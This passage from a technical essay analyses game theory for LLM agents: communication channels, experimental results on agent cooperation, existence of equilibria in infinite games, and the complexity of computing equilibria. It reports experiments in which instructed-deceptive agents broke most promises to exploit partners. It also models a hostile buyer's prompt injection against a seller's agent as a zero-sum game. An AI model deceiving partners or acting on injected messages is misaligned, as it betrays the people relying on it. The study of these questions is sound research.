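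The range can also be too wide. Two players who talk directly both hear every message, so they can't reproduce a mediator's private recommendations. In games without private information, as Gerardi notes, they can reach only lotteries over ordinary Nash equilibria, which narrows the Snowdrift range to 33–50 per cent. Forges (1990) proved in *Universal Mechanisms* that plain conversation can replace the mediator when there are at least four players. Vida and Forges describe work showing that cryptography lets two players with limited computing power reach every correlated equilibrium of a game without private information. Agents that can run code could in principle use such a protocol, so an analyst should be cautious about adopting the narrower range for them.

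### Opening and closing the channel

Experiments can test the argument by adding or removing a message channel while the payoffs stay fixed. If the agents optimise, a channel can move them from one equilibrium to another, but it should have no effect where only one outcome is possible. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes moving players between equilibria as one of cheap talk's main uses in games with several players.

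A pilot experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, fits the first prediction. Four different open-weight models played a four-player Stag Hunt. They never cooperated without communication, but cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time when each could send a single word. The inequalities allow both results, so an analyst could not have predicted either from them alone.

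When the four players were instead two pairs of models from the same families, they cooperated 52.2 per cent of the time without a channel and always with the one-word channel. Related models may be able to coordinate without talking because they reason alike, so closing the channel doesn't guarantee that the agents choose independently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) proposes testing this by having identical models play one round with no channel and no history. Scores above those of independent random play would show that the models are coordinating without either.

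Lorè and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with optimising players. They ran 19,200 ten-round matches using four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and both agents in a match ran the same model. The prompts presented each game in six settings, such as business or international relations, and did not give the number of rounds. In half of the matches, each agent sent one non-binding sentence before every round. Agents changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Messages also raised the share of A moves by 18 to 23 percentage points in every game, and average payoffs by 0.40 to 1.04 per round.

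In the prisoner's dilemma, the rise could still be equilibrium play, since the prospect of future rounds can sustain cooperation. In Harmony, however, an agent can earn at least 3 per round by always playing A, so it must average at least 3 in any equilibrium, however many rounds are played. Silent Qwen 2.5 agents averaged only 2.37, because nearly every pair alternated between A and B, usually in step. With messages, they played A 94 per cent of the time and averaged 4.68. Since the silent agents were not in equilibrium, messages can't have moved them from one equilibrium to another. Gemma 2 was much closer to the theory. It played A 93 per cent of the time even without messages, and adding them made no significant difference to its switching. Across all 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages significantly reduced switching in 71 and increased it in five. The models are small,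 and larger ones might behave more like Gemma than Qwen.

In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues tested whether messages affect agents only by informing them. They replayed recorded decisions with the latest message altered and measured how much each version changed the expected rate of switching. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the rate by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Four irrelevant sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points when the prompt labelled them as unrelated text, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. An irrelevant message from a partner might reasonably worry an agent, but text labelled as unrelated gives no information about what the partner will do. At least part of Qwen's response to text therefore doesn't come from a change in its beliefs about the other player. For Gemma and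 Granite, the partner's latest message had almost no immediate effect, so Granite's large fall in switching over whole matches must have come about in some other way.

The language of the game shouldn't matter to an optimising player either, if the translation is accurate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran 4,320 prisoner's dilemmas and about 1,400 games of Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick played in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, for one round or ten, with and without exchanging messages. Native speakers checked the translations.

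In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made Llama's agents more cooperative in Arabic and in most English conditions, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. They made GPT-4o's agents slightly less cooperative in all three languages. Llama's pattern reversed in Battle of the Sexes, where its Vietnamese agents did as well or better with messages, while its English and Arabic agents often did slightly better without them. The prompts told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, so the agents may not have been pursuing the stated payoffs, and the results for Battle of the Sexes were noisy. But neither problem explains why messages had opposite effects in different languages.

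*When Numbers Start Talking*, a later paper also by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), varied the form of the channel. GPT-4o agents played four two-player games in silence, with English messages, with their own strings of ten numbers, or with random numbers from outside. When the agents were told to communicate through the number strings, the strings were far from random. In single rounds of Snowdrift, no channel had a discernible effect on cooperation. In Stag Hunt, both English messages and the agents' number strings reduced cooperation when a cooperative agent met a selfish one. Adding a channel can therefore make a pair of agents coordinate less well than they would in silence.

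### Who gains from talking

A channel can also change how the payoffs are divided. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had Gemma 3 12B agents play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which one move in ten flipped at random. The prompt stated that each round had a 70 per cent chance of leading to another. Ignoring the flips, lasting cooperation is worth 3/0.3 = 10, while defecting once and facing defection ever after is worth 5 + 0.7/0.3, or about 7.3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even without messages. In practice, agents told only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after a mutual defection 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them. They could use a message to explain a flipped move and announce that they would cooperate next.

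Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, and their partners soon stopped cooperating with them. Deceptive agents did far better in a four-player game in which each agent either harvests apples or does the unpaid cleaning that keeps the apples growing. One deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with a public message channel, while the benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had promised to clean. The benevolent agents cleaned more than they had without messages, even though they could see everyone's past moves and an optimising player would have learned to ignore those promises.

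Madmoun and Lahlou found another way for talk to lower payoffs, in a game where players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish each other. When the pot multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. When the multiplier was 4, every agent that could send messages contributed fully, and the average payoff rose from 458 to 480 tokens. Cooperation increased in both cases, so measuring it alone would have missed the fall in payoffs at the lower multiplier.

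The effect of conversation also depends on who can see the messages. In a group contribution game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), public messages raised average cooperation across several model families from 59 to 92 per cent, while private messages alone raised it only to 70 per cent. Gemini's agents cooperated 55.5 per cent of the time without messages and 31.5 per cent with private ones. They could have ignored the private messages and played as they did without them, so the fall reflects how they used the channel, not a loss of possible outcomes.

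In tasks richer than these small games, an analyst has less reason to expect that the conversation can be left out. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed communication, memory and reasoning in turn from agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4. Removing communication hurt coordination most for both models, because the agents had used messages to decide what to do, who should do it and when.

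The bicycle's seller can run a similar comparison before deciding what to model. In one set of negotiations, the agents would send text with their prices. In a second they would send only prices, and in a third the text would be replaced with irrelevant sentences. If sale rates and prices match across all three, a model of prices and limits is probably enough to predict how these agents trade. If only the third set matches the first, the presence of text matters but its content doesn't. Neither result would support a guarantee against a hostile buyer.

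## Checking that an equilibrium exists

The bicycle sale has an equilibrium even though messages of up to 100 tokens make it an enormous game, because Nash's theorem covers every finite game. If the buyer's agent sends one message and the seller's agent sends one back, a strategy for the seller's agent specifies a reply to each of 10^500 possible openings. The seller's agent therefore has at least (10^500)^(10^500) strategies, which is still a finite number. Longer negotiations are also finite if turns, tool outputs and running time are limited.

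The proof treats a mixed strategy as a list of probabilities. These lists form a set with no gaps or missing edges, and a small change in the probabilities changes the expected payoffs only slightly. Under those conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a combination of mixed strategies in which each is a best response to the others.

A length limit therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists, though it doesn't settle how much computation is needed to find one. Analysts often pick the limit for convenience, and their choice can determine what the equilibrium is. To find out whether it does, they have to know what would happen without the limit.

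### Infinitely many strategies

In 1952, Irving Glicksberg extended Nash's theorem to some games with infinite strategy sets. He showed that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists if every player's strategy set is compact and the payoffs are continuous. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of strategies in it has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set. The prices from $0 to $100, including all fractions of a cent, form a compact set, but the whole numbers don't, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3 and so on converges. Payoffs are continuous if small changes in the players' strategies change the payoffs only slightly.

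Both conditions depend on what "close" means. There is an obvious way to measure the distance between two prices, but there are several ways to measure the distance between two texts, and none is sure to meet both conditions when messages can be any length.

| Distance between two texts | Is the set compact? | Are payoffs continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens changed | No, because ever longer texts close in on nothing | Yes, because different texts are always at least one change apart |
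| Length of the opening they share | Yes, once endless texts are added | Not if the last line of a long message can accept an offer |
| Similarity of meaning | Depends on the measure | Not if the exact wording decides whether a prompt injection works |
| Largest change in payoff from swapping one for the other | Depends on the game | Yes, by definition |

The last of these distances measures texts only by their consequences, which looks promising. But calculating it requires the payoff of each text against everything the opponent might do, and the analyst was missing those payoffs to begin with.

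### The larger-number game

In the standard example of a game with no equilibrium, two players each write down a positive whole number, and the larger number wins. A tie counts as half a win for each.

Row could write 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛ and so on. Row then writes 11 or more only once in 1,024 games, so Column can write 11 and win almost every time. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) explains why no other mixture does better. The probabilities in any mixture add up to 1, so the chance that Row writes more than n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Column can always pick an n large enough to make that chance negligible. The highest chance of winning that Row can guarantee is therefore 0. By the same argument, Column cannot hold Row's chance of winning to any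 figure below 1, so the game has no value.

The game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below ½ either. Whatever strategies the two players use, their chances of winning add up to 1, yet each could raise its own chance to almost 1 by switching. Their possible gains therefore add up to almost 1, so at least one player could gain almost ½.

In some other infinite games without an equilibrium, a player can still get as close as they like to the best possible payoff. In a game that Hanneke and colleagues call "Guess My Number", Alice picks a whole number and Bob wins if he picks the same one. If Alice chooses uniformly at random from 1 to N, Bob's chance of winning is at most 1/N. She can bring that chance as close to 0 as she likes but never to exactly 0, so the game has a value of 0 that none of her strategies attains. Likewise, a seller's agent that can always add another sentence of praise has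 no best response, but it can get within a cent of the upper limit on its payoff.

If the rules of the larger-number game allow at most L digits, the game becomes finite, and its only equilibrium is for both players to write L nines. With three digits they both write 999, and with four they both write 9,999. The value is ½ under every limit, so each side is predicted to win half the time whatever L is, but the prediction of what they write depends entirely on L. A strategy's guarantee also depends on L, since writing 999 guarantees half the wins under a three-digit limit and none under a four-digit one.

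### Contests of definitions

A limit on length is less informative when players can write more than digits. Aaronson's *Who Can Name the Bigger Number?* describes a contest in which two volunteers have fifteen seconds to name a whole number on an index card, using words or mathematical notation precise enough for a mathematician to identify it. In one contest, a boy filled his card with nines and lost to a girl who wrote a row of nines raised to the power 999. She could have named a larger number by stacking more exponents, and someone who knew a faster-growing notation could have beaten that.

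Two agents that write code could play a game in which each submits a program of limited length and scores the number of steps the program runs before stopping. A program that never stops scores nothing. The length limit leaves finitely many programs, so at least one has the highest score, and both players submitting it is an equilibrium. However, no general procedure can find such a program for every length limit.

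The reason comes from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Anyone who knew the highest score for each length could run a program of that length for that many steps, and if it was still running, it would never stop. Any computable upper limit on the highest score would also work, so, as Aaronson explains, the highest scores must grow faster than any sequence a computer can generate.

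Mathematicians study these scores for Turing machines, which are idealised computers defined by a short list of rules. The highest score with n rules is the nth busy beaver number, BB(n). According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), the first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and a team of mostly amateurs proved the fifth in 2024. The sixth is unknown, but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below, and its value is the number of tens in the next tower. Finding the exact value of BB(6) requires solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, an open question in number theory.

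With enough rules, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, cannot settle the answer. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson presented such a result from his work with Adam Yedidia. A social media post by theHigherGeometer (2026) links to a machine with 230 rules that stops if and only if ZFC contains a contradiction. Anyone who could prove the value of BB(230) could run this machine for that many steps, see that it had not stopped and conclude that ZFC is consistent. Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the value of BB(230) either.

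Such a contest has an equilibrium, but it is useless for predicting what real players will do, because they can't find the winning entry. The result depends on which player knows the stronger notation or the cleverer program.

### Contests of computing effort

Players can also escalate by computing for longer. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015) built a version of the larger-number game in which every answer has a limited length. Two players receive the same puzzles, which get steadily harder, and each tries to solve more than the other. Each player submits a program that must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number that sets the size of the game.

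Suppose neither program takes more than n^r steps. When n is large, each will almost certainly solve at most 60r puzzles. Either player could then solve one more by submitting a slower program whose running time grows as a higher power of n. Players may use any power, and there is no highest power, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium or even an ε-equilibrium. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but extremely slow to reverse. A later version of the paper, *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players*, adds that an ε-equilibrium always exists if the players may use any program, however slow. Halpern and colleagues see a similar arms race in Bitcoin, where miners compete to solve puzzles with ever more sophisticated hardware.

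A fixed limit on the number of steps leaves only finitely many ways to play, but Halpern and colleagues show that an equilibrium may still not exist. Their second game starts with matching pennies, after which each player prints as many characters as possible with its remaining steps, and the one that prints more gets a bonus. Generating a random bit takes at least one step, so a player that randomises can switch to the better fixed move, do no worse at matching pennies and print more characters. But if neither player randomises, one of them can gain by changing its coin. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that randomising takes no computation. Language models normally choose their tokens at random anyway, so this failure is probably less of a concern for them than the arms race.

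### Which infinite games have a value

In infinite two-player games where one side always wins and the other loses, only escalation can prevent an equilibrium from existing. An analyst can represent such a game as a table with a row for each of Row's strategies, a column for each of Column's, and a 1 where Row wins and a 0 where Column wins.

The result of Hanneke and colleagues applies to tables with a finite VC dimension, a measure of complexity from machine learning theory. The VC dimension is the largest n for which some set of n columns shows all 2^n possible patterns of wins and losses, each in at least one row. If there is no largest n, the dimension is infinite. In the larger-number game, with ties going to Row, take the columns for 3 and 7. Row loses to both by writing 1, beats only the 3 by writing 5, and beats both by writing 9. No number beats 7 but loses to 3, so one of the four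 patterns is missing. The same is true of any two columns, so the VC dimension is 1. "Guess My Number" also has dimension 1, because no guess matches two numbers. The larger-number game has no value, so a low VC dimension doesn't ensure that a game has one.

The table contains a copy of the larger-number game if the analyst can pick an endless sequence of strategies, alternating between the players, in which each strategy beats all the opponent's earlier ones. A game has the minimax property if the highest chance of winning that one player can guarantee equals the lowest chance the other can hold that player to, allowing for values that strategies approach without reaching. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, when the VC dimension is finite, the game and every smaller game made by deleting rows and columns all have this property if and only if the table contains no copy of the larger-number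 game.

Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, proved that the same equivalence holds for every win–lose game, without the condition on VC dimension. Holzman also reports an extension by Steve Hanneke to zero-sum games with any bounded payoffs. In that extension, the forbidden pattern is an infinite sequence in which the later strategy always does better by at least some fixed amount, so improvements that shrink towards zero are allowed.

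A game that contains such a sequence may still have a value. If Column may also write "infinity", which beats every number, Column can always win by writing it, so the value to Row is 0. An analyst who finds a contest of escalation therefore has reason to look for a move that ends it, such as a buyer's agent refusing to read past the first page.

Holzman gives some simple counting tests that rule out escalation. One requires a cap on how many of Column's strategies any one of Row's can beat. "Guess My Number" passes this test because each guess beats only one number. The larger-number game fails it because larger numbers beat more numbers, without limit.

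The results also support the earlier design for guaranteeing the seller a minimum payoff, in which the seller has a few prompts and a hostile buyer can send any message. The analyst calculates the guarantee against a buyer who only wants to keep the seller's payoff down, so this game is zero-sum even though the bicycle sale is not. It has a value even if messages can be any length, because endless escalation needs infinitely many strategies on both sides and the seller has only a few. That value may be lower than the one the analyst calculates with a limit of 100 tokens, since longer messages give the buyer more ways to attack.

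### Testing the limit

Every game with a length limit is finite and passes these tests automatically, so the analyst has to look for escalation directly. Suppose two sellers' agents describe similar bicycles to one buyer's agent, which chooses the description that lists more selling points. A longer description then always beats a shorter one, so the predicted length for both agents is whatever limit the analyst chose, whether that is 100 tokens or 200.

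Solving the game again with a higher limit can reveal this problem, provided the strategies are compared as well as the payoffs. In the larger-number game, the value stayed at ½ while the strategies changed completely. A second test is to run the old equilibrium strategy against opponents who have the higher limit. If it does as well as before, the original limit was probably harmless over the range tested.

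If the conclusion does change, the analyst needs to find out what actually limits the agents. The limit may be a marketplace rule, the amount of text the buyer's model can read, or cost. If winning the sale is worth $20 and each token costs a cent, a description longer than 2,000 tokens costs more than it could earn. Cost then acts as a length limit, and the prediction depends on the token price, which the analyst can look up. If a token costs a thousandth of a cent, $20 pays for two million tokens, and some other limit will probably matter first.

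The same test works for effort if the analyst raises the number of tool calls or the computing time instead of the length. Cleverness is harder to test because there is no number to raise. The analyst can give one side a stronger model and see whether that side now gains by deviating from the old equilibrium, but a strategy that holds up against today's strongest model may still lose to the next one.

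## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium or a best response

Proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't provide a method for finding it. An optimal mixed strategy over 10^500 messages may also be too long to write down, because it may give each message a different probability. An almost optimal strategy can fit in about 12 megabytes of text, but the time needed to find it doesn't fall proportionally.

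### Short strategies for very large games

Suppose a hostile buyer wants to trick the seller's agent into selling the bicycle for less than its $40 limit. The seller's developer writes a defensive instruction of up to 100 tokens. The buyer, who can't see it, writes one message of up to 100 tokens. The seller's payoff is the probability that its agent refuses, which the buyer tries to minimize, so the game is zero-sum. Each side has about 10^500 strategies.

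Lipton and Young proved in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994) that a player in any two-player zero-sum game can play nearly optimally by choosing at random from a short list of strategies. Ingo Althöfer independently proved the same result that year. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has N strategies, the player can get within ε of the game's value by choosing uniformly from a list of about ln N/(2ε²) strategies, with repeats allowed.

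Let v be the value of the game, and suppose the developer makes a list by drawing k instructions independently from an optimal mixture. Against any one attack, the list's average payoff has an expected value of at least v. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, this average falls short of v by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). There are N attacks, so the expected number of attacks against which the list averages v − ε or less is at most N × e^(−2kε²). This is below 1 once k exceeds ln N/(2ε²). The number of such attacks is a whole number, so when its expected value is below 1, it must be 0 for at least one list. That list averages more than v − ε against every attack.

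| What the opponent chooses | N | List length for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | 2 | 35 |
| A whole-dollar price from 0 to 100 | 101 | 231 |
| A message of up to 100 tokens | 10^500 | 58,000 |
| A prompt of up to 1,000 tokens | 10^5000 | 576,000 |
| A reply to each of 10^500 openings | (10^500)^(10^500) | 6 × 10^504 |

The length of the list depends on the opponent's options, not the player's own. It is an upper bound, and a shorter list can be enough. In matching pennies, for example, a list of two entries is exactly optimal. Reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies every length by 100, while doubling the length of the messages only doubles the length of the list.

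The theorem does not help in the case in the last row. The list grows by about 576 entries for every token needed to specify the opponent's strategy, and a buyer who may plan any reply to any opening has strategies that take 10^500 messages to specify. If the buyer instead chooses a prompt for a known model, the list is short however long the conversation runs.

The buyer also has a short list of about 58,000 attacks, against which no instruction of up to 100 tokens can average more than v + 0.1. Together, the two lists would determine the value to within 0.2. But the proof that these lists exist starts by sampling from an optimal mixture, which the developer doesn't have, and checking a proposed list of instructions means trying all 10^500 attacks.

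Games that are not zero-sum also have approximate equilibria in which each player randomizes over a short list of strategies. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) cites a theorem by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta in which the length of this list grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies and the square of the number of players. For two players with 10^500 messages each and ε = 0.1, the list has roughly a million messages per player.

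### When a program computes the payoffs

The payoff table for the developer and the buyer has 10^1000 cells, too many to write out. But a fairly short program can compute any cell by running the seller's agent on the given instruction and message. Theorists represent such a program as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose inputs are the players' strategies written in binary. An instruction or message of 100 tokens takes about 1,661 bits, so a circuit with about 3,300 input bits can represent the whole table. Theorists then study how fast the work of computing an equilibrium or a best response grows with the size of the circuit.

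*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, and work by Schoenebeck and Vadhan give most of the answers for two players. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Task | Payoffs in a table | Payoffs from a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the exact value of a zero-sum game | Polynomial time | EXP-complete |
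| Find that value to within ε | Polynomial time | S2P-complete |
| Check whether given strategies are an equilibrium | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find an equilibrium of a general game | PPAD-complete | S2P-hard |
| Find an ε-equilibrium of a general game, for a fixed ε | Quasi-polynomial time | S2P-hard |

EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the first entry in the last column rules out a fast general method for computing exact values. The other entries in that column rule one out only if widely held conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are true.

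Approximating the value is easier because short strategies exist. S2P is the class of questions that a judge with little time could settle by comparing one short document from each of two rivals. If the answer is yes, the first rival has a document that wins whatever the second submits, and if the answer is no, the second rival has a document that wins whatever the first submits. Whether the seller's value is clearly above or clearly below 0.5 is one such question. The developer submits a list of instructions, the buyer submits a list of attacks, and the judge averages the payoffs over all pairs. Two lists of 58,000 give about 3.3 billion pairs.

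Fortnow and colleagues also show how to find near-optimal strategies using a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Their method gives every instruction a weight. In each round, the buyer picks the best attack against the current weighted mixture, and the method lowers the weights of instructions that did badly against that attack. With N instructions, the average mixture after T rounds is within 3√(ln N/T) of optimal. For N = 10^500, getting within 0.1 of optimal takes about a million rounds.

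A computer can't store 10^500 weights, but it can store the past attacks, which determine them all. The hard steps are drawing an instruction at random according to those weights and finding the best attack, and the NP solver is used for both. Programs that solve NP problems are often fast in practice, but here they would have to handle a circuit that contains the seller's entire language model.

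The results above allow an error of a fixed size, such as 0.1. A developer whose agent rarely fails may want to know whether the best attack works once in a thousand tries or once in a million, and an estimate that can be off by 0.1 is too coarse to distinguish them. Fortnow and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, estimating a value to within a given factor is harder still.

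### Checking is hard too

Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that confirming a proposed equilibrium is coNP-complete, using a game with one player. The player can take a payoff of 0 or send a message, and a circuit computes whether the message earns 1 or 0. Taking the 0 is an equilibrium only if no message earns 1, so confirming it requires determining whether any input makes the circuit output 1. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard NP problem. Allowing the player to gain up to ε by deviating makes the problem no easier, even for ε = 0.9, because the player can gain either nothing or the whole payoff range.

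Finding a best response in the same game is hard, because if any message earns 1, a best response must also earn 1. A failed search for better responses proves little, because most complexity theorists expect that when no message earns 1, there is in general no short proof of that.

### Games that are not zero-sum, and games with many players

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium of a general four-player game is PPAD-complete even when the payoffs fit in a table, and Chen and Deng later proved the same for two players. The standard PPAD problem has a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. A circuit computes each point's neighbours. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. There must be one, because the path from the first point has to stop somewhere,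 but following it may take exponentially many steps. Similarly, an equilibrium must exist, but there may be no fast algorithm for finding it.

With only two players, allowing a fixed error makes an equilibrium easier to compute. Some approximate equilibrium can be written as short lists of actions, so an algorithm can find one by trying all such lists. This takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

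With many players, allowing a fixed error may not make an equilibrium easy to compute. Rubinstein (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard in circuit games where each player has 10,000 actions. Every game in the proof has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, so even an equilibrium this simple can be hard to find. However, the proof uses an error ε of 10^−8 and does not establish hardness for an analyst who would accept 0.1. It also uses a strict definition of approximate equilibrium, under which every action a player might take has to be within ε of the best.

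Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, extended the hardness result to ordinary ε-equilibria for some small fixed ε. They also showed that if an algorithm can learn payoffs only by trying combinations of actions, the number it has to try grows almost exponentially with the number of players. For n players with two actions each, it grows as 2^(c·n/log n), where c is an unknown constant. A market like Project Deal, with 69 agents, would have 2^69 combinations, or about 6 × 10^20, even if each agent had only two actions.

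Correlated equilibria, which rely on a mediator's recommendations, take much less computation to find than Nash equilibria. Chen and colleagues note that algorithms in which simulated players learn from their regrets find approximate correlated equilibria in a number of trials polynomial in n. An analyst can therefore compute a correlated equilibrium of a large market when computing a Nash equilibrium is infeasible, though the market may have many other correlated equilibria.

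Expecting less of the players does not necessarily make the problem easier. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) requires only that no player choose an action strictly worse than all of that player's other actions, in games where players don't randomise and a circuit computes the payoffs. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is NP-complete for any fixed number of actions per player, which makes it as hard as deciding whether there is an equilibrium without randomisation.

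The problem is hard because an outcome must satisfy every player at once. If each player has ten actions, choosing all actions at random lets 90 per cent of players avoid their worst action on average, and an algorithm can quickly find an outcome that achieves this. Finding an outcome in which more than 10 per cent of players choose a best response is NP-hard. The result is about games with many players and few actions each, and it has little bearing on the bicycle sale, where at most one of 10^500 messages can be strictly the worst.

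### The cost that remains with perfect best responses

Since best responses are hard to compute, a natural approach is to delegate the task to a capable solver, such as a strong language model that reads the opponent's strategies and writes a reply. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) analyzes how much this could help in the ideal case. Each player in a zero-sum game has an oracle that returns an exact best response to any mixture of the opponent's strategies in a single step. Looking up the payoff for any pair of strategies also takes a single step.

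With these oracles, an algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in about √N/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about N steps without them. Hazan and Koren proved that no algorithm can do substantially better than √N in every game, even if it only has to estimate the game's value to within ¼ with probability 2/3. For N = 10^500, perfect best responses reduce the worst case from about 10^500 steps to about 10^250.

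The hard games contain a local search problem, in which the task is to find the lowest of N points by moving between neighbours. A best response gives a neighbouring point that is slightly lower, but not the direction of the lowest point. The best general approach is to test about √N points at random, start from the lowest of them and keep moving to lower neighbours. One of the tested points will probably be among the √N lowest overall, so at most about √N steps remain.

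This result assumes less access to the game than the method that needs only a million rounds, which is why the two seem to conflict. Fortnow and colleagues' method can inspect the circuit, and its NP solver can sample from a weighted mixture of all 10^500 instructions. Hazan and Koren's players are given only payoffs and best responses. An analyst who reaches a company's agent through an interface that returns text is in the same position as those players.

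### Games without long chains

*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) proved that best-response and payoff queries are enough to find an approximate equilibrium even in some infinite zero-sum games, provided the players cannot keep outdoing each other's earlier strategies for long. The algorithm starts with a small game in which each player has one strategy. The players take turns adding strategies, found with their best-response oracles, that improve the small game's value for them by at least a set amount. When neither player can do so, the small game's solution is an approximate equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm is a variant of double oracle, from which PSRO also descends.

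The fat-threshold dimension measures how long an escalation can last. For a given ε, it is the largest m for which an analyst can pick m strategies a₁ to aₘ for one player, m strategies b₁ to bₘ for the other and a threshold θ so that the payoff of aᵢ against bⱼ is

- at least θ + ε whenever i ≤ j, and
- at most θ whenever i > j.

With m = 3, the payoffs look like this:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
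| a₁ | High | High | High |
| a₂ | Low | High | High |
| a₃ | Low | Low | High |

This pattern is the larger-number game cut off after m numbers. If the players in the algorithm kept improving the value for long enough, their strategies would form a longer pattern of this kind than the dimension allows, so the process has to stop.

The bound on the number of best responses is exponential in the dimension and also depends on a second measure of how varied the payoffs are, which must be finite too. The exponent contains a factor of 1/ε⁵, which is 100,000 at ε = 0.1. Even with the dimension and all the constants set to 1, the bound would be 10^100,000, far more than the 10^1000 cells in the full payoff table. An alternative bound, based on a related dimension, would be about 10^43 under the same assumptions. The theorem guarantees that the process ends, which matters for infinite games, but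 an analyst can't use it to plan how much computation a search needs. It is consistent with Hazan and Koren's result because the dimensions can grow with log N, and a bound exponential in log N is a power of N.

Nobody has established the fat-threshold dimension of the bicycle sale or any other realistic free-text game. An analyst can prove that it is at least m by constructing a chain of m strategies on each side. In the contest between two sellers' descriptions, where the one with more selling points always wins, a limit of 100 tokens gives a chain of 20 if each point takes five tokens. A developer who keeps patching an agent against new attacks may produce another chain, if each patch stops all the earlier attacks and none of the later ones.

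An upper limit on chain length is harder to prove because it is a claim about every possible text. One way to prove it is to show that the payoffs depend on only a few features of a message. If every message has the same effect as one of K standard messages, no chain can be longer than K. Best responses would then be enough to solve the game, but the analyst would have little need for them.

### Strategies that are programs

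When agents submit programs or run code, a best response may exist that no program can play. Vicki Knoblauch showed in 1994 that some computable strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have no computable best response. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved this for a large class of repeated games in which later payoffs count for less, including the prisoner's dilemma. Finite automata are weaker machines with a fixed amount of memory. For any strategy that one automaton can play, another can play a best response, but there may be no finite automaton that can find that response.

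In a repeated sale, the best response for the seller's agent can be uncomputable. Suppose that in round n, the buyer's agent asks the seller's agent to choose between two equally good wordings, A and B. The buyer's agent also numbers all possible programs and runs more of them, for longer, in every round. If program n ever stops and prints the wording that the seller's agent chose in round n, the buyer's agent skips one purchase. This strategy is easy to program because the buyer's agent never needs to know whether a program will stop.

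The seller can avoid every penalty by choosing, in each round n, the wording that program n doesn't print, so a best response never loses a purchase. No program can do this in every round. For any program the seller uses, some program k on the list computes which wording the seller's program will choose in round k and prints that wording. The seller's program then loses a purchase in round k, where the other wording would have been safe.

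The seller can still come very close to a best response. If each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, everything after the first 44 rounds makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. The seller's program can simulate the buyer's agent for 44 rounds against every sequence of choices and ignore the later rounds. With discounting, an ε-best response is computable for any ε above 0, though it may take a very long time. A limit on the number of rounds, which deployed agents generally have, removes the problem.

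### What worst-case hardness means for real agents

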